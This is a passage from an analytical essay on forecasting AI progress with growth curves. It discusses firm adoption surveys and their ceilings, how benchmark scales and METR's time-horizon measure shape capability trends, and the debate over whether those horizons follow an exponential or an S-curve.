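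Single readings in this series are not reliable enough to show a change of direction. Between late January and early February 2026, for example, the share fell from 18.9% to 17.5%, then recovered. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a chart titled "AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies", which showed AI use among firms with at least 250 employees slipping from about 14% to 12%. Willison (2026) updated the chart in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. Because the survey question changed, the two series cannot be joined, but under the newer wording use among these large firms rose from about 30% in February 2026 to about 41% in October, so the 2025 dip was not the start of a plateau.

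The European figures show a longer pause. The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat* (2025), citing the EU's statistical office, reports that 7.7% of EU firms with at least 10 employees used AI in 2021 and 8.1% in 2023. An S-curve fitted to those two years would have been almost flat, with a ceiling not far above 8%. The share then rose to 13.5% in 2024 and 20% in 2025.

Several national offices have since published figures for 2026. Germany's are in Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), Finland's in Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) and Latvia's in Centrālā statistikas pārvalde's *Uzņēmumos pieaug mākslīgā intelekta izmantošana* (2026). The last column of the table gives the growth rate r of a logistic curve through the two readings, assuming that every firm will eventually use AI.

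| Firms using AI | Earlier reading | Latest reading | r per year, if the ceiling is 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 13.5% (2024) | 20% (2025) | 0.47 |
| Latvia | 12.2% (2025) | 18.5% (2026) | 0.49 |
| United States | 17.3% (November 2025) | 25.0% (November 2026) | 0.49 |
| Germany | 26% (2025) | 37% (2026) | 0.51 |
| Finland | 38% (2025) | 55% (2026) | 0.69 |

The growth rate r is the increase in ln(f/(K − f)) between two readings a year apart, where f is the level and K the ceiling. Four of the five values are close to 0.5, as if these economies were on the same curve with different starting dates. At that rate, going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes about nine years, similar to the time hybrid corn took in Georgia.

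This result is weak evidence because it depends on the assumed ceiling. If only 45% of German firms will ever use AI, the same two readings give an r of 1.22, rather than the 0.51 calculated with a ceiling of 100%. In 2027, the curve with the 45% ceiling reaches 42%, and the one with the 100% ceiling reaches 50%. Both fit the German data perfectly because any two-parameter curve can fit two points.

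People have taken up AI faster than firms, or at least a larger share of them report using it. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026) uses a quarterly US survey that began asking about generative AI, which produces text, images or code, in August 2024. Between then and November 2025, the share of adults using it outside work rose from 36% to 50%, and the share of workers using it for work rose from 33% to 41%. In the European Union, roughly 40% of people aged 16 to 24 use generative AI for learning, according to the EU's data portal, data.europa.eu.

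### Each measure has its own ceiling

Valid estimates of AI adoption in the United States in November 2025 include 10%, 17%, 41% and 50%. They differ partly because surveys word their questions differently and partly because researchers count different things. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* gives two figures from a single survey. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 18% of US firms used AI in some business function, but the share was 32% when weighted by employment, because the firms using AI tended to be larger. Large firms also use AI more in Latvia, where 63% of them do, compared with 15% of small firms. Workers may also use chatbots without their employer's knowledge, which would push the workers' figure above the firms' figure.

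Surveys designed differently can give much higher figures. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of their firms actively used AI. In October 2026, a survey for the European Commission found that 42% of small and medium-sized companies used AI or "algorithmic management", software that helps managers with tasks such as scheduling (The Brussels Times, *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters*, 2026). That definition includes systems that don't use AI.

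All of these figures count users but don't measure how much each one uses AI. More than two thirds of the executives Yotzov and colleagues questioned used it regularly, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, just under 4% of a 40-hour week.

| Measure | Latest reading | Times it could still multiply before reaching 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Finnish publishing and ICT firms using AI | 96% (2026) | 1.04 |
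| US adults using generative AI outside work | 50% (November 2025) | 2 |
| US workers using generative AI for work | 41% (November 2025) | 2.4 |
| US firms using AI in any function | 25% (November 2026) | 4 |
| Executives' working time spent using AI | about 4% (2026) | 27 |

The true ceilings may be well below 100%, especially for working time, so the last column gives upper limits. Even so, the measures are at different points on different curves. Nearly all Finnish publishing and ICT firms already use AI, so the share that do will hardly change, whatever those firms go on to do with it. A headline about AI adoption "levelling off" in that industry would be right about the share of firms using AI but might be wrong about how much they use it. Benchmark saturation causes the same confusion about capability. Doubling the hours executives spend using AI would also leave the share of firms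 using it unchanged.

Revenue has no natural maximum. It depends on prices as well as use, so it can grow while the number of users stands still, and competition can shrink it while use grows. Nor does revenue show whether buyers and investors get their money back. Every five years, Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) asks a panel of experts to assess the field. According to Constantin's *Stanford AI100 report* (2026), the 2026 panel said that AI "is not yet paying its way". It found that investment in data centres and chips had surpassed earlier booms, but that neither national economic statistics nor company earnings showed much benefit so far.

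Effects inside firms also lag behind the user counts. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives, and nine in ten had seen no effect of AI on employment or productivity at their own firm over the previous three years. The Census Bureau has twice asked businesses how AI affected their total employment. In the winter of 2023–24, when about 5% of firms used AI, 94.6% of the answers were "no change". Two years later, when far more firms used it, the figure was 95.7%, and Tabarrok notes that the rest were split about evenly between increases and decreases. If adoption and impact followed the same curve, the second survey should have found more change than the first.

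### When capability raises the ceiling

Forecasters have trouble estimating even a fixed ceiling on adoption, and the ceiling for AI probably moves, because adoption depends partly on what the systems can do. A law firm that won't use a model that makes up court cases may use one that doesn't. Griliches likewise wrote that better corn hybrids would raise the ceilings he had estimated.

Barr (2026), in *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)*, builds this into a model for investors. The model gives each industry a ceiling on how much of its work AI could transform, about twice as high in finance as in construction, where more of the work is physical and variable. Barr multiplies the ceilings by a factor that grows as AI models improve, and warns that a fixed ceiling can become outdated within the time an investor plans to hold a company. The model is one consultant's framework, and Barr checked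 its scores against the later profit margins of only ten firms. But the warning follows from simple mathematics and does not depend on the model's details.

Let the ceiling grow at a steady rate g, so that K(t) = K0 · e^(gt), where K0 is the ceiling at the start. The logistic equation becomes

df/dt = r · f · (1 − f/K(t))

The table compares a fixed ceiling of 20% with one that starts at 20% and grows at a rate of 0.1 a year. In both cases adoption starts at 1% and r is 0.7.

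| Year | Adoption, fixed ceiling | Adoption, rising ceiling | Level of the rising ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 20% |
| 2 | 3.5% | 3.6% | 24% |
| 4 | 9.3% | 10.4% | 30% |
| 6 | 15.6% | 21.7% | 36% |
| 8 | 18.7% | 33.7% | 45% |
| 10 | 19.7% | 44.8% | 54% |

For the first few years, the two curves are too close to distinguish with a survey. By year ten, adoption under the rising ceiling is more than twice as high, and a forecaster who had correctly estimated the initial ceiling at 20% would badly underestimate adoption by assuming it stayed there. Growth slows under the rising ceiling but does not stop. When r is larger than g, adoption settles at a fraction 1 − g/r of the ceiling, here 86%, and then grows with it at the rate g. An observer who saw growth slow from 70% a year towards 10% could easily mistake this for the approach to a plateau.

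A moving ceiling also complicates the findings of Van den Bulte and Lilien. If the estimated ceiling rises with each new year of data, the cause may be the statistical bias they measured or a real rise in the ceiling, and the estimates alone can't distinguish the two. Either way, someone fitting an S-curve to AI adoption has more reason to think the fitted ceiling is too low than too high.

That advice has limits. The share of firms using AI cannot pass 100%, however good the models become, so a rising ceiling matters most for measures such as working time that still have a lot of room to grow. The ceiling also depends on more than capability. Regulation, higher prices or a serious accident could lower it, as happened to nuclear power while reactor technology was still improving.

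### When early figures exaggerate

Early counts can also be too high, because they include people who are only trying AI out, some of whom will stop. In the Census survey, a firm that used a chatbot once in two weeks counts the same as one that has rebuilt its customer service around AI. Most of the companies using AI or algorithmic management in the European Commission's survey described their use as limited and experimental.

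The Bass model cannot represent people who try a product and then stop using it. It was designed for first purchases of durable goods, so a household that buys a refrigerator and dislikes it still counts as an adopter. AI is mostly a service that customers can stop using at any time. Such a service might attract 30% of people in its first year, another 30% in the second, 20% in the third and 10% in the fourth, with half of each group giving it up after a year. By year four, 90% of people have tried the service, and that total is still rising. But only 50% are using it, the same share as in year three. Applying the Bass model to a service without allowing for people who leave can seriously distort the estimate of its eventual market.

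Bundling also inflates the count. When a software company adds an AI assistant to an office program that a firm already pays for, the firm may be counted as a "user" without having chosen to adopt AI. Low prices have a similar effect. Investors may be covering part of the cost while AI is "not yet paying its way". If so, some of today's use would disappear at prices that covered the full cost, just as hospitals might have bought fewer CAT scanners without federal reimbursement.

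The remedy is to look for figures that trial use and free offers cannot easily raise, such as the share of users still active after a year, hours of use, and the number of customers who stay after a price rise. The figure of 25% of US firms using AI in late 2026 is a good measure of how many use it at all. The figure of 1.5 hours of use a week is a better guide to how much work had changed by the start of 2026, though it covers only executives.

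### Will AI spread slowly whatever it can do?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think the gap between wide use and deep use will last. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between progress in AI methods, the building of useful applications, and adoption. They argue that adoption can go no faster than people, organisations and institutions change their habits and rules, and that it is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. They therefore expect the economic effects of AI to take decades, even if capability continues to improve quickly. They note that about 40% of American adults had used generative AI in 2024, while it assisted with between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

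Economic history partly supports them. Factories did not gain much from electricity until their owners had reorganised production around it. Barr summarises research on this pattern, in which firms first have to pay for retraining and new ways of working, so measured productivity can fall before it rises. The delay can be 20 to 30 years for the most important technologies. The near absence of reported effects on jobs and productivity, three or four years after generative AI became popular, fits this account well, but it would also fit the view that AI is less useful than its promoters believe.

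But AI reaches users through computers and phones they already own, while electricity needed wires, motors and new buildings. This may explain why the share of firms using AI rose by 11 percentage points in a year in Germany and by 17 in Finland. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that these figures only measure how many firms use AI, and that the slow part comes later, when a firm has to change how it works.

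A more serious objection to Narayanan and Kapoor's position is that how much firms must reorganise may depend on how capable the AI is. A firm has to redesign a job around a tool that does a tenth of it and needs constant checking. A system that could take over the whole job, using the same software and answering the same emails as the previous worker, would require much less redesign. If so, the electric motor is a poor precedent, because motors never became able to reorganise factories themselves. Competition could also speed up adoption. Yotzov and colleagues found higher use of AI at younger and more productive firms, and if those firms grow at the expense of the others, AI will spread even if older firms never change their habits. Law, liability and safety testing would still cause delays, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest there.

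The executives in that survey expect noticeable changes but not a transformation, which puts them nearer the slow end. Over the next three years, they expect AI to raise productivity at their firms by an average of 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and to cut employment by 0.7%. Employees expect AI to increase employment by 0.5%. Hours of use are the figure to watch. If they stay at one or two a week while the systems improve a great deal, habits and institutions are probably holding adoption back. A steep rise in hours at firms that have reorganised very little would be strong evidence against the slow view.

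## How the choice of scale shapes a capability curve

Unlike the share of firms using AI, capability has no natural unit. Researchers have to build a scale before they can draw a curve, and their choice partly determines whether the curve levels off, runs straight or accelerates. The same progress can be exponential on one scale and S-shaped on another.

Percentage scores flatten as a benchmark saturates, whether or not progress continues. According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Percentage scores can also miss progress at the bottom of the scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that OpenAI's GPT-2 was much more capable than the original GPT, yet both would score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Steady progress therefore produces an S-shaped curve of scores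 on a fixed test.

Test designers can make a benchmark cover a wider range of ability, but its results become less precise. As *A benchmark is a sensor* explains, 1,000 questions of equal difficulty detect small differences between systems near that level and very little elsewhere. Questions of many difficulties cover a wider range, but only a few of them are near any one system's level, so the results are noisier.

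### Measuring difficulty in human time

METR proposed a scale without a top score in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). For most of its tasks, which mainly involve software, METR pays skilled professionals to do the work and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of the task. Each AI system then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

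p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and p is the probability that the system completes it. σ is the logistic curve again, with a ceiling of 1, and it turns any number into a probability. The fit estimates h and β separately for each system. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

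Solving the equation for a success rate of 80% gives a horizon of h · (1/4)^(1/β), which is about a tenth of the 50% horizon when β is 0.6. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026, METR estimated horizons of about 12 hours at 50% and 70 minutes at 80%.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person two hours; the AI usually finishes them much sooner. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, so the AI's chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5, with a horizon of a little over two hours, succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

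### Estimating ability and difficulty together

Most benchmarks come without human times. Item response theory (IRT), a set of methods from educational and psychological testing, can estimate how hard a question is from the answers alone. Epoch AI uses a similar model for the ECI, treating each benchmark as if it were one question:

score = σ(α(C − D))

In Epoch AI's formula, C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. This is METR's formula with C in place of log h and D in place of log t, except that the slope is set for each benchmark instead of each model. Epoch AI also has to infer difficulty, which METR measures by timing people on each task.

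For example, suppose α is 1 for two benchmarks, and model A scores 73% on the first and 27% on the second. Since σ(1) is 0.73 and σ(−1) is 0.27, A is one unit above the first benchmark and one unit below the second, so the second is two units harder. Model B has taken only the second and scores 73%, so it must be two units more capable than A, and we can predict that it would score about 95% on the first. With many models and benchmarks the comparisons never agree perfectly, so a program adjusts every C, D and α at once until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs.

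Capability and difficulty affect the scores only through their difference, C − D, so adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the scores unchanged. So does doubling them all and halving every α. The data therefore cannot determine the scale's zero or unit, much as early data cannot separate an S-curve's ceiling from its inflection date. Epoch AI sets the zero and unit by convention, fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. This does not mean GPT-5 is 15% more capable, because a different convention would give a different percentage.

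### One ability, three curves

In this example, an underlying ability a rises by one unit a year, from −4 to 4, and we measure it in three ways. The benchmark has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, so the score is σ(a). The index is 140 + 10a. The time horizon is 256 · 4^a minutes, which doubles with every 5 points on the index. Epoch AI found roughly this relation between the ECI and METR's time horizons when it launched the ECI.

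| Year | Ability | Benchmark score | Index | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 2% | 100 | 1 minute |
| 1 | −3 | 5% | 110 | 4 minutes |
| 2 | −2 | 12% | 120 | 16 minutes |
| 3 | −1 | 27% | 130 | 1.1 hours |
| 4 | 0 | 50% | 140 | 4.3 hours |
| 5 | 1 | 73% | 150 | 17 hours |
| 6 | 2 | 88% | 160 | 68 hours |
| 7 | 3 | 95% | 170 | 273 hours |
| 8 | 4 | 98% | 180 | 1,092 hours |

The score follows an S-curve, the index follows a straight line, and the horizon grows exponentially. The pace of progress doesn't change between year six and year eight, but the score gains only ten percentage points, which someone could easily report as progress "hitting a wall", while the horizon grows sixteenfold.

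A logistic curve fitted to the scores has its inflection point in year four because that is when ability matched the difficulty of this benchmark. On a benchmark two units harder, the inflection point would come in year six. A forecaster who saw only the year-four inflection point might wrongly conclude that AI had passed its fastest growth.

### Does capability have a natural scale?

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that none of these curves shows how capability "really" grows, because general capability has no good y-axis. To say that progress is speeding up or slowing down, we need an interval scale, on which one unit means the same amount everywhere. Celsius is an interval scale because the step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30. To say that something has doubled, we also need a true zero, which Kelvin has and Celsius lacks.

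Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Lewis replies that the equal steps come from the choice of σ, the function that relates capability to benchmark scores. Under the logistic function, going from 27% to 50% on a benchmark counts as the same gain as going from 73% to 88%. If capability instead rose in a straight line with the score, the first gain would be about one and a half times as large as the second. The two assumptions fit the benchmark data almost equally well, accounting for 86.4% and 86.8% of the variation in scores. Lewis grants that switching between them would not change the broad picture much. A deeper problem is that even a perfect scale of the ability to answer benchmark questions might be a distorted scale of what we want to know, such as skill at mathematics or usefulness at work.

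A single number also hides differences between kinds of ability. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and lower on a benchmark that uses images. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) splits the index into fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, the ability to act as an agent, and an axis for older question-and-answer tests.

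Lewis also objects that people design benchmarks to separate the models of the day, so changes in the tests can look like changes in the models. Both the ECI and the time horizon appeared to speed up in 2024, when "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, arrived along with many new mathematics and coding benchmarks that suited them. Lewis estimates that the newer benchmarks have slopes about one and a half times as steep as the older ones. Lewis calls this explanation far from conclusive, but if it is right, the agreement between the two measures is weaker evidence of a real acceleration than it seems. Test makers could avoid part of the problem by working out difficulty from the questions themselves rather than from current models' performance, as *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) does with sequence puzzles.

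Lewis doubts that time horizons measure capability, although they look less vulnerable to the choice of scale because an hour is a real unit with a true zero. On METR's suite, the horizon doubles for roughly every additional 6% of tasks that a system completes. The make-up of the suite would produce a similar figure. Its tasks range from about one second to 30 hours, which is nearly 17 doublings, so if they were spread evenly across those doublings, each doubling would contain about 6% of them. A steady rise in the share of tasks completed then appears as exponential growth in the horizon.

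Treating the horizon as a literal amount of capability also gives odd results. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and Opus 4.6, released less than three months later, at 719. Opus 4.6 would then have added more capability than all AI research up to and including Opus 4.5. The same would be true of any model that more than doubled the previous horizon. Lewis suggests that the horizon grows exponentially because people take many times longer over a problem as it gets harder for them. A child may need weeks with a textbook to answer a question that takes a doctoral student an hour, yet few people would call the student hundreds of times better at mathematics.

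Defenders of the time horizon reply that human time was never meant to be a unit of intelligence. Thomas Kwa, a main author of the time-horizon paper, defends it in a January 2026 note for METR as an intuitive way to compare AI with people. Employers pay for labour by the hour, so the length of the tasks an AI can take over has a practical meaning that an index score of 150 lacks. The link between long tasks and sixfold or tenfold growth in the horizon is also partly an empirical finding, since longer tasks might not have been harder for AI. Lewis accepts that "twice as long" might be a fair stand-in for "twice as productive", but notes that test results translate only loosely into useful work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) puts horizons estimated from the ECI at 33 to 41 times those reported for real work inside OpenAI and Google.

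The reply works for a claim about tasks, such as "The length of software task that AI can complete has doubled," because that length is measured in hours and anyone with the tasks can check it. Lewis's objections still apply in full to "AI has become twice as capable," which does not refer to a measure like hours.

If newer systems are no better than older ones, the capability curve will be flat on every scale that ranks the systems in the same order. But whether growth is speeding up, when the inflection point comes, and even whether there is a ceiling can differ between these scales. The ceiling can differ because a score of 100% corresponds to an infinitely high C. A forecaster looking for the inflection point of "AI capability" therefore has to specify the measure first.

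### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's formula assumes that multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor always adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They replaced log t in the formula with a flexible curve f(log t), the same for all the systems. They fitted its shape to the data, letting it rise at different rates but never fall. In a second version, they also estimated a separate difficulty for each task, as IRT does.

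The curve was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. On average, then, a task that takes a person 25 minutes is hardly more difficult for an AI than one that takes 3 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes requires much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both tenfold increases cover the same distance on METR's chart.

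A more flexible curve always fits existing data at least as well as a simpler one, so Nguyen and Fithian ran an out-of-sample test. They repeatedly fitted the models without some families of similar tasks, then predicted the results on those families. Both of their models were more accurate than the straight-line version on all 12 measures. Much of the gain came from six systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most individual systems the difference could be due to chance.

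The leading systems crossed the flat stretch between GPT-4, which had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of about an hour. Some of the apparent progress between these two models probably comes from the scale. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, and neither their fit nor METR's uses release dates.

They also plotted the systems' estimated abilities, the counterpart of C in Epoch AI's formula, after stretching and shifting the scale to match METR's chart. The abilities matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), more closely than the horizons from their own better-fitting model did. METR's chart, which has a logarithmic axis, is therefore very nearly a chart of ability, though its labels in minutes are misleading in one region. This helps explain why Ho and colleagues found a strong correlation (R² = 0.85) between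 their capability scores and the logarithm of the horizon. Nobody knows whether the relation stays straight for tasks much longer than a day, and another flat stretch in that range would make horizons grow quickly with little improvement in ability.

### How precise is a time horizon?

METR's researchers have warned against reading the numbers too closely. Kwa's note gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours, and Kwa admits to having no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Horizons also depend on the kind of work, and were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen than for software tasks.

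Such tests cannot measure a horizon at 99% reliability, which some work would require. Kwa estimates that measuring one would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths. If 2% of the tasks in each range were broken, no system could reach 99% in any range, and the estimated horizon would be zero however good the system was.

The choice of tasks affects both the measured level of capability and its trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228, and the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The estimated time horizons for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The two trends cover slightly different sets of models, but METR thinks the new tasks probably also differ a little in difficulty from the old. Of the 31 tasks estimated to take at least eight hours, only five had been timed with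 people.

In another note for METR, published in March 2026, Alexander Barry examined the statistical choices. In one experiment, he altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled. The few failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve slope gently, so it reached 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures made the curve steeper.

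Task lengths are uncertain too. Barry estimated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. The suite's longest tasks therefore probably include many whose lengths were overestimated. Correcting for this would lower the horizon of Opus 4.6 by perhaps 25 to 40%, though the true effect could be much smaller or larger. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public lowered the horizon by 40%, almost entirely because of a handful of machine-learning problems at which the model excelled.

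Errors of this size matter little for the long-run trend if they affect all the systems alike. With a doubling time of 131 days, cutting every horizon by 40% would shift the curve later by about three months. But Barry's corrections to the 50% horizon were largest for the newest and most capable systems, whose points determine whether the end of the curve seems to bend up or down.

### Benchmark saturation is not a plateau

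On 8 May 2026 METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the task suite it had then. The suite had few long tasks and none over 30 hours. According to *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, Opus 4.6 had succeeded in 98% of its attempts at the 82 tasks shorter than four minutes and 94% at those between 16 minutes and about an hour. Results on such easy tasks are almost no help in estimating the task length at which success falls to 50%. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the confidence interval for that length as 5.3 to 66 hours, and writes that it is very hard to tell different levels of capability apart in that range.

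When a benchmark saturates, a percentage score flattens, but an estimated time horizon becomes erratic because the fitted curve crosses 50% at task lengths where there are hardly any tasks to constrain it. The horizon may then appear to stall or jump for reasons that have little to do with the AI.

To distinguish saturation from a plateau, we need to test old and new systems on harder tasks. If capability has levelled off, the new systems will do no better on these tasks. In the example with three curves, if ability had stopped rising in year five, the score would have stuck at 73%, the index at 150 and the horizon at 17 hours. Scores that stay at 73% through several generations of models are much better evidence of a plateau than scores that stay at 98%. For a similar reason, Epoch AI requires a model to score between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in its indexes for mathematics and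 general software engineering. Mistakes in the answer key can also hold scores below 100%, so someone has to check the answers to the questions that models still get wrong.

Harder tests are slow to build, especially if people have to spend days on each task to time it. A METR employee who replied to the "bigger boat" critique said that MirrorCode, a set of long programming tasks made with Epoch AI, seemed to have become partly saturated during development.

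In November 2026, METR published results from much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also describes these capabilities in its title as "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, so the 16-hour limit in May had been a limit of the test. The systems were weaker on tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

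## The dispute over whether AI time horizons are levelling off

METR's time horizons are a good case for checking how much an early growth curve can tell us. METR publishes its data, and the measure has no top score, so a flattening curve would not automatically mean that the test had become too easy. In early 2026, METR interpreted the data as exponential growth, while other researchers fitted an S-curve and found that its inflection point had already passed in June 2025. AI developers have since released enough new models to settle part of the dispute.

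### METR's exponential trend

In March 2025 METR reported that the 50% time horizon of the leading AI systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the horizons against release dates accounted for 98% of the variation. A linear curve and a hyperbolic one, which rises to infinity at a definite date, both fitted much worse. Extending the straight line, METR expected that within five years AI systems would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month.

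METR gives two reasons for not fitting a logistic curve. It had seen no evidence that growth was slowing, and when the data cover only the left side of an S-curve, small differences in them can produce "wildly different asymptotes", meaning ceilings. Cook's simulations showed that the second reason is sound. But a logistic curve far below its ceiling also shows no visible slowdown, so METR's data could not rule out a ceiling at, say, twenty times the level at the time.

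### An S-curve through the same data

Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania put the opposite case in February 2026, in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They took METR's horizons for 15 models that were the best of their time, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted the curve

h = γ · σ(δ1·d + δ2)

Here h is the horizon, d is the model's release date, σ is the logistic function, γ is the ceiling (K in the earlier formula) and δ1 is the growth rate. The inflection point is the date at which the bracket is zero, which was 6 June 2025 in the best fit. METR's own attempt to fit an S-curve, using models released up to March 2025, had put the inflection point far in the future.

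An inflection point on 6 June implies a ceiling of twice the horizon reached by then. METR's estimates for the leading models on either side of that date were 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April, and 109 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, released in July, so the ceiling would be roughly 190 to 220 minutes. The fit therefore put the inflection point less than six months before the last observation and the ceiling only a little above the longest horizon in the data, 173 minutes. This is the usual error of early fits that Sandberg and colleagues and Modis describe.

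Ge and colleagues offered this with the stated aim of showing how fragile the existing forecasts of exponential growth were, not as a forecast. They called continued exponential improvement plausible and wrote that data alone cannot rule out either view. They later presented the work as a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. The abstract of that version, *Position*, repeats the modest aim, but the paper's subtitle is "AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially". Fragile forecasts don't support that claim, because if several curves fit about equally well, the reader should be less sure of the exponential but has no reason to be sure of a rival curve.

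### Why the S-curve's smaller error means little

In the paper, the S-curve has a mean squared error (the average squared gap between the curve and METR's horizons) of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. Since no horizon in the data exceeded three hours, these figures must be in squared minutes. Their square roots give typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes.

The comparison favours the S-curve because it measures both curves' errors in minutes, and Ge and colleagues fitted the S-curve to minimise those errors. METR fitted the exponential to minimise errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so that being wrong by a factor of two counts the same for a five-minute horizon as for a two-hour one. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fair.

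The table shows what errors in minutes leave out by comparing a logistic curve with METR's estimates for five of the other models. The curve has its inflection point on 6 June 2025 and a ceiling of 207 minutes, and it passes through METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (56 minutes) and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (173 minutes). It should be close to the curve in the paper, though not identical.

| Model | METR's estimate (minutes) | S-curve (minutes) | Miss in minutes | Miss as a factor |
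|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 | 0.07 | 5 | 74 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 8.5 | 0.7 | 8 | 12 |
| o3, April 2025 | 94 | 78 | 16 | 1.2 |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 109 | 120 | 11 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 138 | 134 | 4 | 1.03 |

The curve gives the first GPT-4 a horizon of about four seconds, whereas METR had measured more than five minutes. This is a poor fit, but the error in minutes is smaller than the one for o3.

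METR's margins of error suggest that it is fairer to measure errors as factors. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2.5 to 10.3 minutes for the first GPT-4 and from 68 to 281 minutes for GPT-5, so both estimates could be off by a factor of about two. Four seconds is far outside the GPT-4 interval. But a single miss of 71 minutes on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose interval ran from 81 to 411 minutes, would account for the exponential's entire error across the 15 models. The difference between 27 and 340 may therefore come largely from noise in the last few points.

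The S-curve also has three adjustable numbers, while the exponential has two, and Ge and colleagues measured the errors on the same 15 models they used to fit the curves. They list testing on the same models as a limitation, but considered it unavoidable with so few models. They ask researchers to check which curves forecast better as new data arrive.

If time horizons were following a logistic curve with an inflection point in June 2025, their doubling time should also have been getting longer well before then, because percentage growth on such a curve has fallen by half by the inflection point. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that the doubling time was getting shorter, from about 210 days historically to 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first eight months of 2025.

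### Four curves that fit equally well

A reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, avoids most of these problems by treating all the curves alike. It uses item response theory and allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. It assumes that ability follows one of four shapes over time. A straight line in ability means exponential growth in the horizon, because ability in this model is close to the logarithm of the horizon.

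| Ability over time | One-month horizon reached | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (exponential horizon) | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 |
| Power law (can speed up or slow down) | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 |
| Quadratic (superexponential horizon) | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 |
| Saturating (S-curve) | almost never | none |

All four curves fitted METR's data from January 2026 about equally well. The reanalysis scored them by how well each predicts results left out of the fit, and the scores differed by at most about six points, too little to show which curve is best. Yet three of the curves reach a one-month horizon on dates that span ten months, and the fourth almost never reaches it. The gap is wider for longer horizons. For a horizon of 125 years of human work, which some forecasters associate with fully automated programming, the average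 dates are December 2029 for the quadratic and July 2032 for the straight line.

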